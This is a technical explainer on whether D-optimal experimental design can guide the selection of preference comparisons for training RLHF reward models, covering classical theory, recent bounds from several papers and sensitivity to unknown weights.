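# Can D-optimal design be trusted to choose preference comparisons when the reward model is a neural network?

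## What is a D-optimal design, and what does it guarantee?

D-optimal design is a statistical method for choosing measurements when the budget covers only some of them. The experimenter writes down a model with unknown parameters, lists the possible measurements, and selects those that would estimate the parameters most precisely. The D stands for determinant, which is used to measure that precision. Statisticians have studied such problems since at least 1918, when Kirstine Smith published optimal designs for fitting polynomial curves. The field's central theorem dates from 1960.

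To train AI systems, developers pay people to compare pairs of AI responses, and several research groups have recently used optimal design to choose the pairs. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to lists of candidate answers, motivated by the cost of good human annotation. But the classical theory covers models that are linear in known features, with noise of a known form. The models that developers train on these comparisons are neural networks, which meet neither condition.

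### Learning a reward from comparisons

The comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good demonstrations, but many qualities that developers want, such as tone or harmlessness, have no single correct answer to imitate. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example of a preference comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then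 train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

Since the scores have to come out of wins and losses alone, the modeller needs a rule linking the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the probability that A wins is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If responses A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore can't reveal the absolute level of a reward.

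Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \theta^\top f$, where $f$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the response and $\theta$ holds the $d$ unknown weights. The reward gap is then $\theta^\top z$, where $z = f(A) - f(B)$ is the difference in features. Fitting the weights becomes ordinary logistic regression with $z$ as the input. If the two responses have the same value for a feature, that entry of $z$ is zero and the label gives no direct information about the feature's weight.

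Liu and colleagues describe a neural reward model as a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single score. The inputs to this new layer serve as $f$. There are 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in GPT-3. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so $f$ changes along with $\theta$.

Labels for such a model are expensive. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, describes teams spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a contract of about half a million as one of the smaller ones. Buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Comparisons also seem to work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, so a team cannot simply rely on labels it bought for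 an older system. Many teams instead get their labels from another AI model.

Generating responses costs much less than labelling them, so a developer can easily have far more unlabelled pairs than it can afford to have judged. Random labelling draws pairs uniformly from this pool. Active learning picks the pairs whose labels should improve the estimate most, either in one batch or step by step as answers come in. D-optimal design is one rule for choosing them. Slides for the Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give a possible saving of 80% of annotation cost, but cite no experiment for the figure.

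### Why a determinant

The derivation is cleanest if annotators report a number in place of a verdict. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Imagine a much finer version, so that the label on pair $i$ is

$$y_i = \theta^\top z_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are uncorrelated, average zero and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every pair. Nyarko (2019), in *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, starts from this model, which suits studies where people compare products described by a list of attributes.

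Least squares estimates the weights as $\hat\theta = M_N^{-1} \sum_i z_i y_i$, where

$$M_N = \sum_{i=1}^N z_i z_i^\top$$

is the information matrix of the $N$ labelled pairs. Putting the model for $y_i$ into the estimate gives $\hat\theta = \theta + M_N^{-1} \sum_i z_i \varepsilon_i$. The estimate is therefore right on average, and its error is a weighted sum of the noise terms. Because those terms are uncorrelated with equal variance, the sum $\sum_i z_i \varepsilon_i$ has covariance $\sigma^2 M_N$, and so

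$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) = M_N^{-1}\,(\sigma^2 M_N)\,M_N^{-1} = \sigma^2 M_N^{-1}.$$

The precision of the estimate depends only on which pairs the annotators see, not on the answers they give. The appeal of classical optimal design is that the experimenter can therefore calculate this precision before paying for any answers.

For win-or-lose labels, a similar formula holds approximately in large samples, without $\sigma^2$ and with a weight $p(1-p)$ on each term $z_i z_i^\top$. The weight is 1/4 for an evenly matched pair and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. The weight depends on the rewards that the labels are meant to reveal, a difficulty that the constant-noise model does not have. If every choice were a coin flip, every weight would be 1/4, and this constant factor would not affect which design is best. Nyarko relies on this to apply designs from the linear model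 to Bradley-Terry.

A covariance matrix is still not a single number, and of two designs each may be the more precise about something. One way to settle the matter is to look at the set of weights that remain plausible, at 95% confidence say, once the labels are in. With normally distributed errors this set is an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$,

$$\{\theta : (\theta - \hat\theta)^\top M_N (\theta - \hat\theta) \le c\,\sigma^2\},$$

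with the constant $c$ fixed by the confidence level. It is narrow in directions that the chosen pairs have probed well and long in the others. Its volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M_N}$. A D-optimal design is the allocation of labels that makes this determinant as large as possible, and therefore the ellipsoid as small as possible. If the chosen pairs leave even one direction of $\theta$ untouched, the determinant is zero and the ellipsoid stretches to infinity.

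Doubling the number of labels on every pair doubles $M_N$ and multiplies its determinant by $2^d$. The $d$-th root of the ratio between two designs' determinants therefore gives how many times more labels the worse design would need to match the better one, and so how much more it would cost. With ten features, a determinant a thousand times larger is worth only about twice the labels.

Finding the best whole number of labels for each pair is a hard combinatorial problem. The usual workaround, described in the lecture slides *Statistical estimation*, is to let $\xi_i$ be the share of the $N$ labels that goes to pair $i$ and to treat the shares as continuous. The information matrix per label is then $M(\xi) = \sum_i \xi_i z_i z_i^\top$, and the covariance of the weights is $(\sigma^2/N)\,M(\xi)^{-1}$. Because $\log\det M(\xi)$ is concave in the shares, any local maximum that a numerical search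 finds is also a global maximum.

A design can also grow one pair at a time. Adding a pair with feature difference $z$ to an information matrix $M$ raises $\log\det M$ by

$$\log(1 + w\, z^\top M^{-1} z),$$

a formula that the Stanford slides apply to linear reward models and, after a local linear approximation, to nonlinear ones. Here $w$ is $p(1-p)$ for binary labels and 1 in the constant-noise model. (A small prior term keeps $M$ invertible before the first labels arrive.) The quantity $z^\top M^{-1} z$ is, up to the factor $\sigma^2$, the variance of the predicted reward gap for that pair. With constant noise the greedy rule therefore comes down to labelling whichever pair has the least certain predicted gap. Repetition pays less and less: a pair with variance 1 adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on its first label, which cuts its variance to 1/2, and a second label on it adds only $\log 1.5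 \approx 0.41$. This is why D-optimal batches tend to be varied without any separate rule to make them so.

### Precise weights and precise predictions

Volume is one of several ways to summarise the covariance. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of $M(\xi)^{-1}$, which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance, $z^\top M(\xi)^{-1} z$, over the pairs in the candidate pool.

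If the experimenter rescales the features or replaces them with independent linear combinations of themselves, every design's determinant changes by the same factor, so the D-optimal design stays the same. The A-optimal design generally changes, because it minimizes a sum of variances, which depends on the units of each weight. This is a fair reason to prefer the determinant for the internal features of a neural network, which have no natural units.

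One might expect D and G to disagree as well, since small volume and a small worst case are different aims. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that they coincide. Take a pool whose feature differences span all $d$ dimensions, and measure prediction variance in units of $\sigma^2/N$. Their theorem states that three properties of a design are equivalent:

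- it maximises $\det M(\xi)$;
- it minimises the largest prediction variance over the pool;
- its largest prediction variance equals $d$.

The prediction variance, averaged over the design's own shares, is always exactly $d$, because $\sum_i \xi_i z_i^\top M^{-1} z_i$ is the trace of $M^{-1}M$. No design can therefore push its maximum below $d$. If the experimenter starts moving a tiny share of the labels from the current design to some pair $z$, $\log\det M$ initially changes at the rate $z^\top M^{-1} z - d$. Shifting labels towards a pair with variance above $d$ would therefore raise the determinant, so a D-optimal design has no such pair, and its maximum variance is exactly $d$. Conversely, if no pair has variance above $d$, no small shift can raise the determinant. Because $\log\det M$ is concave, no larger shift can raise it either, so the design is D-optimal.

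Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend using the result as a check. Someone can guess a design from symmetry, compute the prediction variance of each pair in the pool, and know that the guess is optimal if no variance exceeds $d$. Every pair that receives labels must then have a variance of exactly $d$, since the average over labels is $d$ and no pair exceeds it. The theorem applies to continuous shares, but they also show that rounding to whole labels worsens the design by at most a factor of $1 + O(1/N)$.

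A D-optimal design guarantees a worst-case variance of $\sigma^2 d/N$ over the pool, the lowest any allocation can achieve. Even under this ideal design, a linear model on 4,096 features could need 409,600 labels to bring the worst variance in the pool down to a hundredth of the noise variance of a single label. The guarantee covers only pairs in the pool, and a pair of a kind that the pool lacks may have a much larger variance.

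### Three responses, worked by hand

Suppose three responses to one prompt differ only in length, with short, medium and long coded as $x = -1, 0, 1$. They form three pairs.

Suppose first that reward is linear in $x$, so there is one weight to estimate. The feature differences are 1 for short against medium, 1 for medium against long, and 2 for short against long. Their squares, 1, 1 and 4, give the information per label. With one weight, the determinant is $\xi_1 + \xi_2 + 4\xi_3$, which is largest, at 4, when every label compares short with long. The variance of the estimated weight is then $\sigma^2/(4N)$. An equal split has information $(1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2$ and variance $\sigma^2/(2N)$, so it needs twice as many labels to reach the same precision. Comparing only short with long meets the theorem's condition for optimality, because the prediction variances are 1/4, 1/4 and 1, and the largest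 equals $d = 1$.

Under this design no annotator ever sees the medium response, which is harmless only while the reward really is a straight line in $x$.

Now let the reward bend, with both $x$ and $x^2$ as features, so that medium length can be better or worse than either extreme. The feature vectors of the three responses are $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Up to sign, the differences are $(1, -1)$ for short against medium, $(1, 1)$ for medium against long, and $(2, 0)$ for short against long. With shares $\xi_1, \xi_2, \xi_3$ in that order, the information matrix is

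$$M(\xi) = \begin{pmatrix} \xi_1 + \xi_2 + 4\xi_3 & \xi_2 - \xi_1 \\ \xi_2 - \xi_1 & \xi_1 + \xi_2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying out gives

$$\det M(\xi) = 4(\xi_1\xi_2 + \xi_2\xi_3 + \xi_1\xi_3).$$

The expression is symmetric in the three shares and is largest when each is one third. The matrix is then diagonal with entries 2 and 2/3, and its determinant is 4/3. Its inverse has entries 1/2 and 3/2, so each of the neighbouring pairs has prediction variance $1/2 + 3/2 = 2$, and the extreme pair has $4 \times 1/2 = 2$. All three equal $d = 2$, as the theorem requires. This agrees with a result in Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, that equal shares for all pairs are D-optimal when the alternatives are equally good.

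The same model shows how far the criteria can part company.

| Shares (short–medium, medium–long, short–long) | Determinant | Sum of weight variances | Largest prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (D- and G-optimal) | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 (A-optimal, rounded) | 1.24 | 1.87 | 2.73 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The A-optimal design moves labels towards the neighbouring pairs, because only they carry information about the weight on $x^2$. This improves the sum of variances by about 7%, but makes the worst prediction over a third less precise. Dropping the short–long pair does only mild harm as measured by the determinant. After taking the square root, since $d = 2$, the loss is equivalent to needing about 15% more labels. But the variance for the dropped pair doubles. The bottom row shows the design that was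 optimal for the straight line.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation used several conditions, most of them without comment:

- The features are known before labelling starts, and they stay fixed. The information matrix is built from feature differences, so if $f$ changes during training, the determinant that the experimenter maximised belongs to a model no longer in use.
- The reward is linear in those features. The formula for the error of $\hat\theta$ took $y = \theta^\top z + \varepsilon$ literally. Any part of the true reward that the features cannot express becomes bias, and a covariance matrix contains no term for bias.
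- The noise is known, at least up to a common factor. Kiefer and Wolfowitz allow $\sigma^2$ itself to be unknown, because it multiplies every design's covariance equally. They do not allow it to vary from pair to pair in some unknown way, as it does with binary labels.
- The labels are independent, or at any rate uncorrelated. Two labels from an annotator with a weakness for long answers share part of their error, and Liu and colleagues stress that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. The derivation also treats the pairs as fixed in advance. Choosing the next pair in the light of earlier answers breaks that condition. Newer confidence bounds, such as the one in Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cover this case at the price of a wider ellipsoid.
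- Precise weights are the goal. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on decisions under uncertain preferences, separates measurement, where uncertainty is something to reduce, from reward maximisation, where the aim is to choose well in spite of it. A developer mostly wants a language model that gives good responses. The determinant takes no account of which errors in the weights would change the choice of response and which would make no difference.

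## What has been proved about optimal design for preference labels?

If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $N$ well-chosen comparisons can reduce the worst error in a predicted reward gap to roughly $d/\sqrt{N}$, however many pairs the candidate pool contains. Several groups have proved versions of this since 2024. They differ in whether they use early labels to choose later pairs and in how they measure success, but their main theorems all assume a linear reward and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to rankings.

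### Designs fixed before labelling starts

Mukherjee and colleagues choose among lists, each made up of $K$ candidate answers to a question, which an annotator ranks from best to worst. The rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, in which an answer comes first with probability proportional to $e^r$ and each later place is filled in the same way from the remaining answers. A list contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking it adds that many terms $zz^\top$ to the information matrix. Their method, Dope, finds the share of labels to give each list to maximise the log-determinant. It replaces the unknown weights $p(1-p)$ with a constant lower bound, so the whole design can be computed before any labels are collected.

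Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single pairs to lists of $K$ answers. They replace the prediction variance of a pair with the sum of the variances of all pairs in a list. The D-optimal design minimizes the largest such sum, which then equals $d$. The squared errors in the predicted gaps, summed over the worst list, are therefore at most of order $K^6 d^2/N$. For two answers, this means the error is at most of order $d/\sqrt{N}$. The factor $K^6$ makes the bound about 244 times larger for five answers than for two, and only a factor of ten comes from summing over more pairs. A ranking of five answers surely contains more information than one comparison, and Mukherjee and colleagues say that their dependence on $K$ may not be tight.

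*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) introduces ODPO, a method for choosing comparisons from a pool of prompts with several responses each. ODPO computes a near-optimal design over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, collects the labels in one batch and fits the weights once. The paper bounds the simple regret, which is the true reward lost on the worst prompt in the pool by picking the response that the fitted model scores highest instead of the truly best one. If the feature vectors and the true weight vector have length at most 1 and $N \ge d^2$, the regret is at most of order $d/\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that for any selection method there is some pool and some weight vector with regret of at least order $d/\sqrt{N}$, so no method can improve the worst-case dependence on $d$ or $N$.

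However, the leading constants of the upper and lower bounds are 30 and about 0.0017, a ratio of nearly 18,000. Under the length limits, regret can't exceed 2, so the stated upper bound on average regret is informative only when it is below 2. With ten features, that takes more than 400,000 labels. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, the condition $N \ge d^2$ alone requires about 590,000. The theorem shows how error scales, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

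ODPO also needs the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues show that when prompts arrive one at a time and the method must pick a pair of responses for each before seeing the next, an adversary who controls the responses can keep any method's regret above a fixed constant. An informative pair may appear only once, and the method cannot go back to it for more labels.

### Designs that respond to earlier answers

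*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) presents APO, an algorithm that chooses comparisons one at a time. After each label, APO refits the weights and searches all prompts and all pairs of responses for the pair with the largest uncertainty, $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $H$ is the information matrix with each $p(1-p)$ estimated from the current fit. An annotator then labels that pair. This selection rule differs from the greedy D-optimal rule only in ignoring the candidate pair's own factor of $p(1-p)$. At the end, APO averages the weights from all rounds and uses the average to pick responses.

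The lost reward at the worst prompt is then of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/N}$, where $\kappa = 1/(p(1-p))$ and $p$ is the highest probability of one response beating another that the assumptions allow. The value of $\kappa$ is about 9.5 when $p$ is 88% and about 1,000 when $p$ is 99.9%, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $\kappa$. The rates for Dope and ODPO contain no $\kappa$ because their limits on the lengths of features and weights cap every reward gap at 2, which means no response beats another more than about 88% of the time.

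Scheid and colleagues object that it is impractical to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues address this by collecting labels in batches. In their setting, people compare the trajectories of an agent, such as a robot, that acts over many steps. To produce a particular trajectory, the agent first needs a policy that leads to it, and searching over policies for the most uncertain comparison is computationally intractable in general. Their algorithm instead draws a random weight vector from a normal distribution around the current estimate, with more spread in the uncertain directions, and trains a policy for the reward those weights define. It collects unlabeled pairs of trajectories until labeling them all would increase the determinant by a set factor. A greedy D-optimal step then chooses which pairs to send to annotators, who can work in parallel.

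| Method | When answers affect the choice | What the theorem bounds | Rate, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dope (Mukherjee and colleagues) | never | squared gap errors, summed over the worst list | $K^6 d^2/N$ |
| ODPO (Scheid and colleagues) | never | lost reward at the worst prompt | $d/\sqrt{N}$ |
| APO (Das and colleagues) | after every label | lost reward at the worst prompt | $d\sqrt{\kappa/N}$ |
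| LRPO-OD (Schlaginhaufen and colleagues) | after every batch | reward lost during $T$ rounds of training | $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$ |

Dividing the last rate by $T$ gives an average loss of $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$ per round, which is worse than APO's rate by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Random exploration usually adds this factor. The D-optimal step does not improve the bound, since Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove the same rate for a simpler version that has every pair labelled. Earlier work that they cite shows that in the worst case any method with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of labels proportional to $T$. So their theorem shows that selecting pairs increases regret by at most a constant factor, and the evidence that it reduces the number of labels comes from their experiment.

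### How much worse is random labelling?

Random labelling does badly when some direction of the feature space appears in very few pairs. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, all but one of $L$ questions involve the same two features, and the remaining question involves a third. Random labelling gives that question a share of $1/L$, and the bound on the squared error for numerical ratings rises from order $d^2/N$ to order $dL/N$. If annotators compare the two answers instead, the D-optimal design gives that question half of all labels. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 labels, it would get 500 labels, compared with about one under random labelling.

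Das and colleagues prove a theorem using a similar example. Each of $m$ prompts has two responses. The feature difference between them is $(1, 0)$ at all prompts but one, and $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ at the remaining prompt. Under the true weights, the first response's reward is higher by $\log(m-1)$ at every prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels at randomly chosen prompts, the probability is at least 90% that the remaining prompt gets no label and every label prefers the first response. The fitted model then uses only the first feature, so it picks the wrong response at that prompt and loses about 6.9 units of reward.

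APO would label the odd prompt within its first two choices, and if both labels come out as expected, they already point the estimate in the right direction. APO's theorem does not establish this, because the lead is so large that $\kappa$ is about a million, and after 50 labels $d\sqrt{\kappa/N}$ is about 280, far above any possible loss. APO's advantage in this example also depends on judging a model by its worst prompt. Random labelling gets 999 of the 1,000 prompts right, and its loss averaged over prompts is below 0.01. The example therefore gives developers a reason to prefer the design if they care about rare prompts, perhaps because the dangerous requests are among them, but very little reason if they care about average quality.

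### From shares to a batch

An optimal design gives the share of labels each pair should receive, which an annotation team must turn into a list of pairs to label. Because the log-determinant is concave in the shares, standard convex solvers can find them, and Mukherjee and colleagues use one. For large pools they recommend the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which Scheid and colleagues also use. It starts from some initial shares and repeatedly moves some of the labels to the pair with the largest prediction variance. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, the largest variance at the optimum is $d$, so the algorithm can stop once the largest variance is close to $d$. Scheid and colleagues state their final bound for a design whose largest variance is up to 50% above $d$.

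With $d$ features, there is always an optimal design that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs or lists. Rounding each of their label counts up to a whole number therefore adds at most that many labels, which is 666 for 36 features but about 8.4 million for 4,096. ODPO rounds up this way. Dope draws lists at random in proportion to their shares of the labels, although its theorems assume that each list receives exactly its share. Both may send the same pair to annotators many times, and the theory treats each repeated label as independent evidence.

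The greedy method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues adds one pair at a time instead of computing fractions. It always chooses the pair that raises the determinant most, and stops early if the determinant reaches the value that labelling every collected pair once would have given. In the earlier example of short, medium and long responses, with length and squared length as features, the feature differences are $(1,-1)$ for short–medium, $(1,1)$ for medium–long and $(2,0)$ for short–long. The prior term is the identity matrix, so the determinant starts at 1, and every label has the same weight. The middle columns of the table show each pair's variance, $z^\top M^{-1} z$, before the choice.

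| Label | Short–medium | Medium–long | Short–long | Choice | Determinant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | short–long | 5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | short–medium (tie) | 11 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.73 | medium–long | 21 |

After the first label, $M$ is diagonal with entries 5 and 1, so its inverse has entries 1/5 and 1. The short–long pair now has variance $4 \times 1/5 = 0.8$, and each neighbouring pair has $1/5 + 1 = 1.2$. The second step labels a neighbouring pair, which multiplies the determinant by $1 + 1.2$, from 5 to 11. After three steps each pair has one label, matching the equal shares of the exact design. The determinant is then 21, higher than for any other choice of three labels.

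The numbers in each column never rise, because a new label can make $M$ larger but never smaller. The variance of every other pair therefore stays the same or shrinks, and so does the gain from labelling it later. This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, is why the greedy method works. Suppose the best batch of $k$ labels would raise the log-determinant by $G$. At any stage, adding that whole batch to the labels already chosen would bring the total gain to at least $G$. Because returns diminish, at least one pair in the batch would close $1/k$ or more of the remaining gap by itself. The greedy method picks a pair at least as good, so each step leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ steps, less than $1/e$ of $G$ is left, so the greedy batch achieves at least 63% of the best gain.

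That 63% applies to a logarithm, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. If the best batch increased the information 100-fold in every direction, the theorem would guarantee only an 18-fold increase from the greedy batch, as a geometric average across directions.

The practical version of APO saves computation by scoring all pairs once, taking the most uncertain ones as a batch, and updating the matrix only afterwards. Suppose the pool holds three prompts whose short–long pairs all have the difference $(2,0)$. This version selects all three pairs, so the determinant is 13 and the batch contains no information about whether medium length is better than either extreme. Das and colleagues prove their theorem for the version that chooses one pair at a time.

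### The papers' own experiments

Mukherjee and colleagues made the reward linear in every experiment they report. Besides two synthetic tests, they took 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked model answers, and turned each question-answer pair into 100 features. They fitted weights to the real rankings and used those weights to simulate annotators. Dope needed 150 simulated rankings to do as well as the next best method did with 500. On comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, with 36 features, it needed 300 where the alternatives needed 1,000. These tests show that the design saves labels when its assumptions hold, with $d$ small and the features exactly right.

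Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated cart that must balance a pole. They generated the preferences from the simulator's built-in reward, which again has a true weight vector. The version with D-optimal selection performed best and used far fewer labels than the others. Scheid and colleagues report no experiments in their main text.

Das and colleagues are the exception, because their simulated annotators are neural networks and the reward need not be linear in the features. On film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs for a reward model built on GPT-2. With 5% of the 5,000 pairs, APO produced a more accurate reward model than random labelling did with 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with another reward model as the annotator, responses from the APO-trained language model won 60% of the time against those from random labelling. For the second test,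 they built a pool in which more than half of the pairs were near-ties, because careful selection would matter there. The theorem doesn't explain these encouraging results.

### Where the proofs use linearity

The proofs share a structure that is easiest to see in Scheid and colleagues. For a given prompt, let $a^*$ be the features of the response with the highest true reward, $\hat a$ those of the response with the highest fitted reward, and $z = a^* - \hat a$. Write $\theta$ for the true weights, $\hat\theta$ for the estimate and $\|v\|_M$ for $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$.

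1. The fitted model scores $\hat a$ at least as high as $a^*$, so $\hat\theta^\top z \le 0$, and the lost reward $\theta^\top z$ is at most $(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top z$. This step needs no linearity. With any reward function, a developer who picks the top-scored response loses no more than the error in the predicted gap.
2. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits that error into two factors, $\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_M \, \|z\|_{M^{-1}}$. Here linearity is essential, because the error has to be the product of a mistake in the weights and a fixed, known vector.
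3. With high probability the first factor is at most of order $\sqrt{d}$. This uses linearity again. The true reward must correspond to some weight vector, the features must stay fixed during training, and the fitting problem must be convex, so that the optimiser reliably finds the best weights.
4. The design keeps the second factor to about $\sqrt{d/N}$ for every pair in the pool, by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. This is pure geometry, and it holds for any fixed list of vectors, whatever the reward looks like.

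Multiplying the two factors gives $d/\sqrt{N}$. APO reaches the fourth step by a different geometric argument. Each label multiplies the determinant by one plus the chosen pair's variance, and bounded features limit how large the determinant can become, so the variance of the chosen pairs cannot stay high for long. Since APO always chooses the pair with the highest variance, no other pair's variance can stay high either.

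The second and third steps fail for a neural network trained end to end, but the fourth still holds. The design will therefore show small variances across the whole pool even if the reward is unrelated to the features. Scheid and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, as do Das and colleagues. The features are then known and fixed, but people's preferences may still not be linear in them.

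In an appendix, Das and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity. They assume instead that the true preference probabilities belong to some known class of functions (realizability), and that every prompt has a response with at least an even chance of beating each of the others. They measure the uncertainty of a pair by the largest disagreement about it between any two functions that fit the labels so far. In place of $d$, the bound contains the size of the class and its eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no answer can be inferred from the earlier ones. The loss, now measured in win probability, still falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the method no longer uses a determinant, and they work out the eluder dimension only for the linear Bradley-Terry case. For a network, choosing a single comparison would mean searching through all the networks that fit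 the data for the two that disagree most. Their experiments use the linear formula.

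## What changes when the noise depends on the reward being estimated?

With win-or-lose labels, an experimenter can't compute the best design in advance, even if the reward is linear in known features. Each pair's information includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which depends on the reward gap $\theta^\top z$, so finding the best pairs for estimating $\theta$ would require already knowing $\theta$. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem still applies to the rescaled vectors $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,z$, but those vectors also depend on $\theta$.

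### How far apart should the two responses be?

If the reward has one feature and one weight $\theta$, a label carries information $z^2p(1-p)$ about the weight, where $z$ is the difference in the feature between the two responses and $p$ is the probability that the better one wins. In terms of the true reward gap $u = \theta z$, this is $u^2p(1-p)/\theta^2$. Since $\theta$ is fixed, the best pair maximises $u^2p(1-p)$. A larger gap increases the information through $u^2$, because a small change in the weight moves the predicted gap further, but reduces it through $p(1-p)$, because the outcome is easier to predict. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u(2p-1) = 2$, so the best gap is $u \approx 2.40$, at which the better response wins about 92% of the time.

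So the comparisons closest to a tie are not the most informative ones here. With a single feature, two responses tie only if they have the same value for it, and the label then gives no information about the feature's weight. With several features, a pair can also tie because an advantage in one offsets a disadvantage in another, and a label on such a pair helps to estimate the ratio of the two features' weights.

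To use the result, the experimenter guesses the weight and picks pairs whose gap would be 2.40 if the guess were right.

| Guess, relative to the true weight | True gap in the chosen pairs | Better response wins | Efficiency | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 9.60 | 99.99% | 1.4% | 70 times as many |
| half | 4.80 | 99.2% | 42% | 2.4 times |
| correct | 2.40 | 92% | 100% | – |
| double | 1.20 | 77% | 58% | 1.7 times |
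| four times | 0.60 | 65% | 19% | 5.3 times |

Guessing the weight too low is more dangerous than guessing it too high, because it leads to pairs that are too far apart, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks almost exponentially as the gap grows. If the guess is a quarter of the true weight, the worse response wins about once in 15,000 comparisons, so nearly every label is predictable in advance.

### Designs for an unknown weight

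A locally optimal design is the best design for one particular guess at the weights, and that guess can affect which pairs are labeled. In the earlier example of short, medium and long responses, the D-optimal design with two features split the labels equally among the three pairs. With win-or-lose labels, that split is still D-optimal if all three responses are equally good. If the reward instead rises by the same amount from short to medium as from medium to long, the best split depends on the size of that step. Once the step exceeds about 1.06, long beats short at least 89% of the time, and the D-optimal design drops the short–long pair and splits the labels evenly between the other two. If the true order were short, long, medium, it would drop the short–medium pair instead. The experimenter therefore needs to know the ranking before choosing the comparisons used to estimate it.

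With a step of 2, equal shares, which require no guess about the rewards, reach 77% efficiency, while a design that drops one of the neighbouring pairs because of a bad guess reaches only 41%.

In *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*, Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008) study this dependence in small examples that they can solve completely, and show that the structure of the locally optimal design changes substantially with the weights. In *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe study designs that use only as many pairs as there are weights to estimate. They prove that if each alternative is drawn as a point and each compared pair as a line, the lines in any such D-optimal design form a single path through the alternatives, as they do here once the short–long pair is dropped.

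One response is to use a maximin efficient design, which Graßhoff and Schwabe propose in the preprint of their paper. It makes the lowest efficiency over all the plausible weights as high as possible, even if another design would be better for any particular weights. With one feature, if the guessed weight may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, aiming for a gap of 2.2 instead of 2.4 raises the worst efficiency from 42% to about 52%, and lowers efficiency by only 1% if the guess is correct.

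A Bayesian design averages the criterion over a probability distribution for the weights. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen use this approach to schedule tournaments, where earlier results already give some idea of the players' strengths.

Transport researchers have long had to choose between such designs, because they use choices between hypothetical trips to estimate what travellers would pay to save time. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, simulated travellers choosing between a faster trip and a cheaper one. They computed a D-optimal design on the assumption that an hour is worth \$20, then varied the true value from \$0 to \$100. The design did best when the true value was between \$10 and \$30. Below \$5 and above \$40, it was the worst of the main designs they compared. Bayesian versions worked over a wider range of true values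 if their prior distribution was wider. The researchers conclude that choosing questions at random arguably works as well as any other design, especially after removing questions where one option is both cheaper and faster.

The remaining classical approach is to learn the weights while collecting labels. A two-stage design uses estimates from a pilot to design the rest of the survey, and a fully sequential design updates after every answer or batch. Walker and colleagues found two-stage designs less robust than designs that use no guess of the weights. They also describe earlier work by Bliemer and Rose in which repeated updating did as well as a design that used the true weights from the start, but made the survey more cumbersome.

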